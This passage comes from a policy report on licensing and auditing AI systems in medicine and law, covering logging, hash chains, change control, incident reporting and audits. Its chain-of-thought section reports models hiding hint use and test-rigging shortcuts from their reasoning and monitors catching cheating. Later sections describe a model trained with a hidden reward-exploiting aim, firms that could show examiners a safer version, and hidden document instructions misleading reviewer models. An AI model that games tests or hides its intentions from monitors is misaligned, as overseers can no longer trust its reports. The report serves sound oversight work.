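The patient mentioned ibuprofen, but the model left it out when it called the checking tool. The interaction list was not at fault, because it received only one drug. Without the tool-actions field, an investigator would know only that no warning had appeared, and might spend weeks examining the list. With the field, an engineer can search every case from version 41 for medicines that patients named and the model did not pass on. The 40-second approval also suggests that the human review needs attention.

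The records field should include both searches that found nothing and records that the system never requested. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy preferred the middle option for health records, which would usefully add the patient's reason for declining to share them.

The later outcome is the hardest field to fill, because the company may never hear from the hospital. It can message patients after 30 days and ask, but many won't reply. The company should then record the outcome as "unknown", because an analyst could mistake a blank for a good outcome.

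A debt-claims service could use the same nine fields. The records would be invoices and bank statements, the tool actions would include filing the court form, and the outcome might be a judgment issued a year later.

### Detecting later edits

A company under investigation has a motive to edit its log. Software engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash chain. A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and for the standard functions nobody has published a practical way to write a second text that matches the first. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Real fingerprints usually have 64 characters, but these invented ones have four:

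| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 Patient mentions ibuprofen | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10:06 Interaction check on lisinopril only | 4f1a | 92c7 |
| 3 | 10:09 Order sent to pharmacy | 92c7 | d03e |

Suppose someone later changes entry 1 to record that the patient takes no other medicines. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes, say, b85d, but entry 2 still contains 4f1a, and the mismatch shows that entry 1 was changed. A careful editor would also recalculate entries 2 and 3 to make the chain consistent again, but it would no longer end in d03e.

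The method therefore works only if somebody outside the company already holds the fingerprint d03e. The company could send its latest fingerprint to the licensing authority every hour without revealing anything about patients. Surety, an American time-stamping firm, began publishing such fingerprints in the classified pages of the *New York Times* in 1995.

A hash chain can show that an entry was changed after it was written, but not that an entry was never written or was false from the start. If the software never logs a case, the rest of the chain still matches. If it wrongly writes "no other medicines" at 10:02, the chain preserves the error. Anyone can also change an entry undetected before its hash has been sent outside the company.

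An authority can look for omissions by comparing the log with records that the company doesn't control. Each of Doctronic's renewals involves a $4 payment, a query to the national pharmacy network and an order to a pharmacy. If pharmacies received 2,000 orders and the log contains 1,990, the log is missing ten. False entries are harder to catch, but patients could help if each received a copy of what the system recorded. The woman in the example might well have noticed that the ibuprofen was missing.

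Hash chains are cheap, well understood and easy for outsiders to verify, so an authority could require them now.

### Running the case again

The Cicero Institute's model bill would make companies store each version of their AI system so that an auditor can replay a patient's treatment. But a replay may give a different answer even if the company has kept and disclosed everything.

A model can give different answers to the same question, partly because it chooses words with deliberate randomness. Answers can still vary with the randomness switched off. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers. Because the computer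 rounds each sum, the totals differ very slightly, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The company rewrote the calculations so that all 1,000 answers matched, but this made the model slower. A firm that rents its model from a supplier can't make that change itself.

The outside data may also have changed. A pharmacy query repeated in October will return prescriptions that did not exist in March. The log therefore has to contain the data the query returned, not just a note that the system made the query.

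Replaying a case many times, rather than once, shows how often the fault recurs. If the system renews the lisinopril in 96 of 100 replays, the fault is consistent and has probably affected similar patients. If it does so in 2 of 100, this patient received a rare answer. Either way, the log is the evidence of what happened in March, and the replays only help to explain it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

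Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An investigator may not be able to tell from this text why the system did what it did. Suppliers often provide only a summary, and even the full text can leave out what drove the decision it appears to explain. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, models received hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. That model is now old, but newer evidence suggests that training can make the omissions worse.

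The evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts fell by accident on the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for instance by rigging a program's test instead of fixing the program. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

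- Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run that produced these figures was not part of any production model, so they don't describe a product on sale.

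Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist yet.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how they used a second model to look for cheating in coding tasks at OpenAI in 2025. The second model caught 95 per cent of certain kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60 per cent when it could see only the actions and outputs. They also warned that penalising the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions, which is close to what happened in Google's run.

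Investigators should base their findings on the system's actions and use its reasoning as a lead. If the reasoning includes "kidney tests are normal" but the log contains no test result, the investigator has grounds to open a case. If it includes "I checked for interactions", only the tool call proves that the check took place. An authority should also avoid marking systems down for the content of their reasoning, because that would give developers an incentive to train systems to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. It can ask developers whether any part of training has already done this.

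### European rules on logging

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on AI logs, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, so it wouldn't guarantee the nine fields in the lisinopril example.

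Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the firm that develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system. Other laws can require longer. Providers must also keep the product's technical documentation for ten years. Six months is short for logs of professional work. In Utah, for example, a patient generally has two years after discovering an injury to sue for malpractice, and at most four years after the treatment. A log kept only for the European minimum could be deleted long before the lawsuit began. A licensing authority should set the retention period for logs to match the time limits for complaints and claims.

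These logging duties are not yet in force. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A prescribing system that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification would normally belong to the second group.

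The duties may not apply to legal services at all. The list of sensitive uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, but not a service that prepares claims for private clients. A regulator of lawyers in an EU country would then have to write its own logging rule into the licence.

### The international logging standard

The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard on logging, which could add the detail that Article 12 lacks. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, products built to that standard are presumed to meet the matching part of the Act.

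The international text on logging is ISO/IEC 24970. CEN and CENELEC's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into three groups: operational events, such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request; events found by automated monitoring, such as a suspected attack or a drift in the model's behaviour; and events from human oversight, including manual interventions. Separate clauses cover required and recommended information, storage, and third-party access. According to the introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", so an authority has good reason to review the list of fields after the first few months.

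Progress has been slow. Voting on the draft ended in February 2026, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached its final draft. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it at that stage. The related European standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards can skip the final vote if this round goes well, and that any comments will be left for the next edition.

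An authority can already borrow the draft's structure. But the standard is meant for all kinds of AI systems, so the authority would still have to decide which fields a prescription or a court claim needs.

### What Utah requires

In the proposal attached to its agreement, Doctronic told the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that it would log "every decision point in the AI system" and make the logs available for review. The agreement doesn't list which fields the logs must include. It requires checks on the integrity of software and information, but it doesn't mention a hash chain or a copy held outside the company. It sets no retention period. Doctronic says only that it stores patient data no longer than continuity of care and quality assurance require.

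The agreement also exempts Doctronic's AI from the requirement in Utah's telehealth law that providers create medical records, keep them and make them available to each patient. Patients may still have a right to their records under other privacy and data-protection laws, which continue to apply. Even so, the waiver is hard to justify, because the company has promised to log everything, so the record already exists, and the patient is the person most likely to notice a mistake in it.

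Pharmacies hold a second record of each renewal. The law firm Quarles asks in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* how prescription records will show that an AI issued a renewal. Doctronic promises to identify these renewals clearly to pharmacists. But each order also carries a doctor's name, and if a pharmacy's software saves only that name, its records will attribute the decision to a doctor who may never have seen the case.

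### Changing a licensed system

A developer who finds the missing-ibuprofen fault will want to fix it that day, but the fix creates a new version of the system. Change control is the set of rules for deciding which new versions may go into use and what testing they need first.

American device law has a method for this. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts:

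1. The developer describes the specific changes it expects to make.
2. It explains how it will make and test each one, including the results that the new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The developer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan. An eye-screening company might list support for a new camera, provided sensitivity stays above 85 per cent on a fixed set of test patients. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the developer can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that goes on learning after release don't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned them and the first assessment covered them.

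A licensing authority could write a plan of this kind into each licence:

| Change | Main danger | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly drug-interaction list | A missing or garbled entry | Automated checks, then stored cases involving the changed drugs |
| Code that enforces a hard limit | A forbidden order gets through | Every drug in the catalogue |
| Wording of the model's instructions | Side effects on unrelated answers | All private test cases, several times each, and the adversarial tests |
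| New model | Any behaviour may change | All of the above, then a new period of supervised practice |
| New drug or type of client | No evidence for the new group | An application to widen the scope of practice |

With these rules, the 52 updates a year to an interaction list could go through with only automated checks, and the authority could spend its time on the few changes that might alter the system's judgement. The fix for the missing ibuprofen would probably be a change to the instructions, or ordinary code that compares the conversation with the tool call. The code would be the safer fix, because engineers can test it separately from the model.

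The method is well established for narrow devices but harder to apply to general language models, because nobody can describe in advance what a supplier's next model will do differently. A plan can still specify the tests the new model must pass.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't specify which updates to the AI system need retesting. The company's proposal mentions regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters, and says that clinical outcomes will feed back into the AI's training. The office's director must approve changes to the proposal in writing, but the company could reasonably argue that the proposal already allows for these updates.

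### When a supplier retires a model

Many companies rent a model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They can often request it by a general name, which the supplier may redirect to a newer model, or by a dated version that stays fixed. If a company uses the general name, the supplier could change the model in the licensed system without the company knowing. An authority should therefore require the dated version and make the company record it in every log entry.

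Suppliers eventually withdraw dated versions too. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. At its pace from January to September, Doctronic's AI would complete about 130 renewals in 60 days, around half the number a single medication group needs to leave the first phase. With only that much notice, a new model couldn't leave the first phase before the old one was withdrawn.

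The licence should specify what happens in that gap. The company could keep a second model that has already passed the tests, or physicians could go back to approving every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the company runs an openly available model on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw it, but the company has to maintain the model itself.

Replays also become harder once a supplier retires a model. A company that rents its model never has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it can't store them for two years as the Cicero Institute's bill would require. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise outside investigators access to them. An authority that wants replays would have to secure that access in the supplier's contract before granting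 the licence.

### A second model as reviewer

Physicians can read only a small part of a large log, but a second model can read all of it and pass suspicious cases to them. Doctronic's proposal includes this kind of automated review for every patient interaction, along with alerts for medication errors and dangerous drug interactions. The agreement doesn't state how many errors the reviewing model misses or how many false alarms it raises.

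Suppose a service issues 2,000 renewals in a month and 20 contain an error. The second model catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound renewals. It therefore sends the physicians 117 cases, 18 with errors and 99 without. A random sample of 117 renewals would contain about one error on average. On these figures, automated review is worth having, even though most of its alarms are false.

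The two missed errors are among the 1,883 cases that nobody flagged. If physicians read 200 of those cases at random, they would probably find neither error. The company can measure the miss rate more efficiently by planting cases with known errors, the method already suggested for checking human reviewers.

Published error rates come from other tasks, so they do not give the miss rate for prescription renewals. The reviewer in the OpenAI experiment missed 5 per cent of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and 40 per cent when it could not. NOHARM's automatic marker worked from specialists' lists.

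Two models may also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A company should therefore choose a reviewing model from a different supplier and test both models on the same difficult cases. Even then, the reviewer can't find a drug that the patient never mentioned. A hidden instruction in an uploaded document might also mislead both models.

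An authority can already rely on automated review to find cases for people to read, but it can't treat a case that the second model passed as one that a person has checked.

### Reporting incidents

Logs stay with the company, so an authority also needs a rule that makes the company report serious problems promptly. Existing rules differ in what they count as an incident and how long they allow:

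| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline after it learns of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| FDA rules for device manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
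| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Complaints, and any adverse health outcome of a renewal that the company becomes aware of | None stated |

For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, because European device law already requires manufacturers to report serious harm within similar deadlines.

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Utah's definition, for example, leaves out dangerous renewals that a physician stops before they reach the pharmacy. The FDA's rule on malfunctions is the only one in the table that clearly covers near misses. An authority needs reports of near misses because they reveal the same faults as injuries and usually come first. It could require a report whenever a reviewer stops a dangerous decision. For a debt-claims service, the definition might cover a missed time limit,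 a claim filed without the client's approval, or confidential documents sent to the other side.

If a company must report only the incidents it "becomes aware" of, it also has a reason not to look for them. The authority can require the company to contact every patient after a set period and report how many replied.

Deadlines written for ordinary products may be too long for a system that acts constantly. A service that handles a million renewals a year would issue about 41,000 more during the 15 days that European law allows for reporting an incident. The licence could require the company to stop the affected type of decision at once, send a short notice within a day, and explain the cause later. The company should also keep the faulty version intact. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

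Utah's general process for new applicants is stricter than Doctronic's agreement in one respect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to include adverse events in every monthly data report, and it has a channel for reporting them sooner, but it still sets no deadline. Participating companies may also get capped penalties, or perhaps 30 days to fix a breach without penalty. The office should exclude late incident reports from that grace period, because the system may repeat the same error on other patients while the company delays.

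## Audits of the system and of the firm that runs it

Much of the evidence an authority receives comes from the company seeking the licence. For example, Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its renewals, and the company keeps the logs. The usual remedy is an independent audit, carried out by people the developer neither employs nor controls. But the word "audit" covers several kinds of examination, and a company that has passed one may never have undergone the others.

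### Three things to audit

Auditors can examine how a firm is managed, how its system behaves, or whether its statements are true. For example, a regulator could send auditors to a service that prepares debt claims to examine any of these.

Auditors examining the firm's management read its procedures, interview the solicitor in charge, go through the complaints file and check who approved the last ten updates. They might find that nobody has opened the monthly error reports since March, but they probably wouldn't learn that the system misreads the dates on some invoices unless a client had complained.

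Auditors test the system's behaviour by running private cases and adversarial tests on it, and might find a fault such as misread dates within a day. These tests wouldn't show whether the firm would have noticed the fault on its own or told its clients.

Auditors test the firm's claims by trying to verify specific statements. Suppose the firm has told the regulator that a lawyer checks every document before it goes out. The auditors pick 200 sent documents at random and compare the time each one was sent with the time a lawyer first opened it. If 14 were sent before any lawyer had opened them, the claim is false, even if the documents were good. This kind of audit has a weakness, because a firm that promises very little will pass easily.

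### What the auditor can see

An auditor with more access can detect more kinds of fault:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers to the auditor's own test cases | Wrong answers and broken rules | Causes, and whether clients get the same version |
| Instructions, code and logs | How the product works and what it did in past cases | Missing hard limits, unreported errors, unannounced updates | Events that the software never logged |
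| Internal documents and staff | Test results, incident files, interviews | Bad results the firm left out, checks that nobody did | Faults that the staff don't know about |
| Model internals | Weights, internal activity, sometimes training data | Some hidden aims that questioning doesn't expose | Behaviour that nobody can yet interpret |

In an experiment that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known faults in the way its answers were scored. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, and because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. But it does show that three days of questioning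 can miss something that teams with more access find.

A firm that rents its model can't hand over the weights. For a narrow service this may not matter much, since the instructions, code and logs are enough to verify hard limits and trace past errors.

Access also protects against a company that cheats. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for the legal website Lawfare, discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions only during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI company could likewise give examiners a more cautious version than its clients get. An auditor who sees only outputs may never notice, but one with access to the live service can compare the tested version's fingerprint with the one in the service's logs.

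### What the regulator checked at Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised the firm, rather than its software, in May 2025. This was the first time the SRA had approved a firm that provides its services purely through AI.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm's service works. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the time limit has passed and looks up company records to see if the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and asks the client to review the facts. If the debtor replies, it analyses the reply and drafts a response. It can then issue a claim and prepare the papers for trial.

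The SRA's own announcement sets out what the regulator looked at. It sought reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also checked how the firm managed the risk of invented facts and citations. Several conditions limit what can go wrong:

- The system takes a step only if the client has approved it.
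- It cannot propose case law, where language models are especially prone to invention.
- Named solicitors answer for every output and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm must carry at least the minimum insurance that all regulated firms need.
- The firm supervised claims more closely during the launch.

The service is at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because a person confirms each action. That person is the client, whose approval is a good check on the facts but not on the law. A plumber, for example, can confirm that a customer never paid, but he probably can't tell whether the claim form leaves out a point that the law requires.

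The ban on case law is sensible and probably has little downside, since most small debt claims depend on what the parties agreed and who paid. It doesn't prevent other legal errors, such as misquoting legislation. Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports that a London court reprimanded a large law firm this year over AI-drafted letters that twice misquoted insolvency legislation.

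The solicitors' responsibility is the clearest of these protections. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice to the profession, points out that AI has no separate legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable however they prepared the work. Firms must also have their regulated work supervised by someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years. Insurance gives clients someone to claim from, but an authority should check how the policy counts repeated errors, because an insurer might try to treat one software fault that harms 300 clients as a single claim with a single limit.

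The announcement mentions no test cases, error rate, pass mark or outside tester. Philip Young, the firm's founder, told Legal Futures that the regulator spent eight months on a "very exhaustive" review of the product, the people and the risks, so the regulator may have seen more than it published. The published account is mainly an audit of management, with some attention to the product's design. This fits the SRA's general approach of setting standards without prescribing how firms meet them. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* adds that the regulator agreed monitoring arrangements with the firm, but doesn't specify what the firm has to report.

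### Garfield's record since

By June 2026, clients had started more than 600 claims, and the firm had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Canadian Lawyer reports that almost all the claims settled before a hearing.

A freelance consultant's claim for £7,000 in unpaid fees went to trial. Garfield drafted the claim, the response to a counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. A human barrister then argued the case for three hours at Wandsworth County Court. The judge awarded the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. The consultant paid Garfield about £400.

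This is encouraging, because the other side's lawyers had good reason to attack the papers. But it is one case, and the barrister's advocacy may have mattered as much as the preparation. The totals for the other claims come from the firm and don't show how many claims failed, how many clients complained, or how often a lawyer had to correct a document, which are the figures a regulator would most want. "Resolved" could also include disputes that clients settled for much less than they were owed.

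Published accounts differ on whether lawyers check the documents. *Canadian Lawyer* writes that Garfield prepared everything for the trial without a human lawyer's involvement. Two months earlier, in Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, Young had said that a lawyer checks documents created by a language model before the firm issues them. He added that lawyers rarely change anything, and that the human check might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right, but the case for dropping the check depends on how often lawyers correct the documents, which an independent auditor could measure from the firm's logs in a few days.

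### Later authorisations in England

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. LawFairy assesses whether people qualify for visas, settlement or British nationality. Its founder wrote the immigration rules into ordinary software, so the same facts always produce the same result. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports his view that the system needs no continuing supervision, because immigration lawyers and others have tested it thousands of times. He found that auditable decisions were the key to persuading the regulator and the insurers.

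An auditor can read every rule in such a system and run every path through it, which allows a much fuller examination than is possible with a language model. The main danger is cases that the rules don't capture. Thomas quotes a lawyer who warns that the software might not recognise that a person's situation falls under an exception. LawFairy's record is still short. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes its first completed consumer case. A Swiss man came to the firm after discovering that his adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software found the right route and set out the reasoning. A solicitor then identified further problems and took the corrected application through to approval.

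Other new firms keep lawyers more closely involved in the work. At Conclusive Legal, a litigation firm that opened in November, a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reports that in one test the firm's system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document. Even if that count is right, the true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. The figure also leaves out false alarms, and planted issues may be easier to find than real ones.

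Firms can sometimes choose their regulator. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers regulates Farringdon, an AI-powered firm that handles property sales, according to Today's Conveyancer's *Legal-technology founder launches AI powered conveyancing firm*. TNW (2026) reports that a rival called Keith applied to the same body instead of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because its founders thought the council was better suited to a disruptive technology. They may be right about the council's expertise, but regulators that compete for firms have a reason to keep their audits light.

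A company can also stay outside regulation, because English law reserves only some legal work. In late November, the government published a response to a parliamentary committee that gave four examples of companies using AI to widen access to justice. Three of the four were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). One of the three, the employment-law service Valla, employs solicitors under a two-year waiver that the SRA granted in April 2025, according to the SRA's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. An expensive audit for licensed firms could push more companies to offer only work that needs no licence.

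### New York's compulsory hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and notify candidates, but the law leaves everything else to the market.

The main calculation compares how often a tool recommends people from different groups. If it recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. As a rule of thumb, federal officials have treated a figure below 80 per cent as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, notes that the audits measure only one type of bias, by race and gender. They need not show whether the tool picks people who can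 do the job.

Only about 5 per cent of the employers checked had published an audit, in either of two counts. The study's investigators, most of them students, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports 14 audit reports and 12 notices for 267 employers. A separate search cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

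The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* explains that the law applies only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by giving that role to human managers. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, uses one with a manager in charge, or is ignoring the law.

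Most of the published audits showed no bias beyond the federal rule of thumb. Consumer Reports cites research suggesting that many tools exceed it, and the investigators concluded that employers were probably withholding bad results. A bad audit could invite a discrimination lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise it to withhold the audit, even though this breaks the publication rule. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get a good result. If 12 of those 60 publish but only 1 of the other 40 does, 92 per cent of the published audits are favourable, compared with 60 per cent of all the audits.

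The city agency responsible for enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the agency had missed, compared with the one the agency had found. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of the bias audits themselves. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

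A licensing authority can enforce an audit requirement by refusing a licence to any company that doesn't submit an audit. It should decide for itself which companies need one. If a company could avoid the audit by having a doctor click "approve" on every case, the rule would encourage the rubber-stamping that Public Citizen fears. The authority should also register each audit before it starts and receive the report directly from the auditor, so that a company can't commission three audits and submit only the most favourable.

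### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York's rules disqualify auditors who helped to build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still picks the auditor and pays the fee. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an article for employers, is subtitled "Choose Your Auditor Wisely". The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the auditor largely decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even if everyone is honest, an employer can therefore look for an auditor whose choices suit it.

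The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers then assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

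The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure than the quality of a medical judgement. But a licensing authority could copy the whole arrangement cheaply. It would keep a list of approved auditors, assign one to each applicant, set the fee, and collect the money through the application charge. It would also pay a second team to repeat a sample of the auditors' work, because an auditor on a fixed fee can otherwise increase its profit by doing less work.

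Utah is partway there, since its AI office approves the third parties that vet new proposals.

### Certification of the firm's management

The international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires a firm to have an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certifier first reviews the documents and then visits the firm to check whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

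Anyone could call themselves a certifier, so certifiers must follow rules too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence that certifiers of AI management systems need, including knowledge of both AI and auditing. It builds on an older standard that forbids certifiers from auditing a management system they recently helped design. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certifiers. The firm still chooses and pays its certifier, but a lenient certifier risks losing its accreditation.

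Management certification is therefore a well-developed procedure, but it is limited in what it certifies. The auditors check that the firm assesses its risks and acts on the results, but the firm largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. No part of the process requires the system to get a set share of prescriptions right. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate, and in 2026 its models broke into outside systems through a misconfigured test environment. An authority can't treat the certificate as evidence of how a system behaves, although the break-ins don't make it worthless, since well-managed firms also have accidents.

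An authority could reasonably ask for the certificate as a condition of licensing. It should check the scope, because the certificate may cover one product or office and not the service to be licensed. It should also ask for the auditors' list of failings, which contains more information than the certificate.

### Conformity assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold. For most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the system. The main exception is biometric identification, where the provider needs an outside certifier, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official standards.

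AI in medical devices falls under European device law, which requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Once these duties apply, a prescribing system could therefore face an outside audit in Europe, while a hiring tool would not. An authority that receives a European declaration should first check who did the assessment.

When the Act does require a notified body, that body examines the technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. It can demand more tests or carry them out itself. If everything else proves insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. This is a useful template for a licence because the auditor starts with the less intrusive forms of access and has a legal right to the more intrusive ones.

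An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself satisfy the Act. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives a firm more freedom to set its own objectives. European standards bodies have therefore been writing a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286.

### Auditing the company behind the model

Audits of the largest AI developers are at an earlier stage. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants to set standards for them. Under its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to judge their practices against relevant standards. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with access and confidence increasing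 at each level. AAL-1 is a system audit over a limited period. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI, and *Frontier AI auditing* gives AAL-2 as the near-term goal for leading developers. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its information security, safety decisions and the systems it uses only internally.

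An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported. It is the first American state law to do so. Elsewhere, the pressure for audits may have to come from customers and insurers, according to The Decoder. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These employees may know best what needs checking, but an auditing body should disclose and limit donations from people inside the industry.

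A licensing authority should not confuse these audits with an audit of the product it is licensing:

| | Audit of the model developer | Audit of a professional product |
|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI or Anthropic | A prescription-renewal service built on a rented model |
| Main concern | Large-scale misuse, stolen models, loss of control | Harm to individual patients or clients |
| Typical question | Can outsiders steal the weights? | Does the system refer patients with kidney disease to a doctor? |
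| What stays outside | The product's instructions, tools and clients | How the supplier trained and secured the model |

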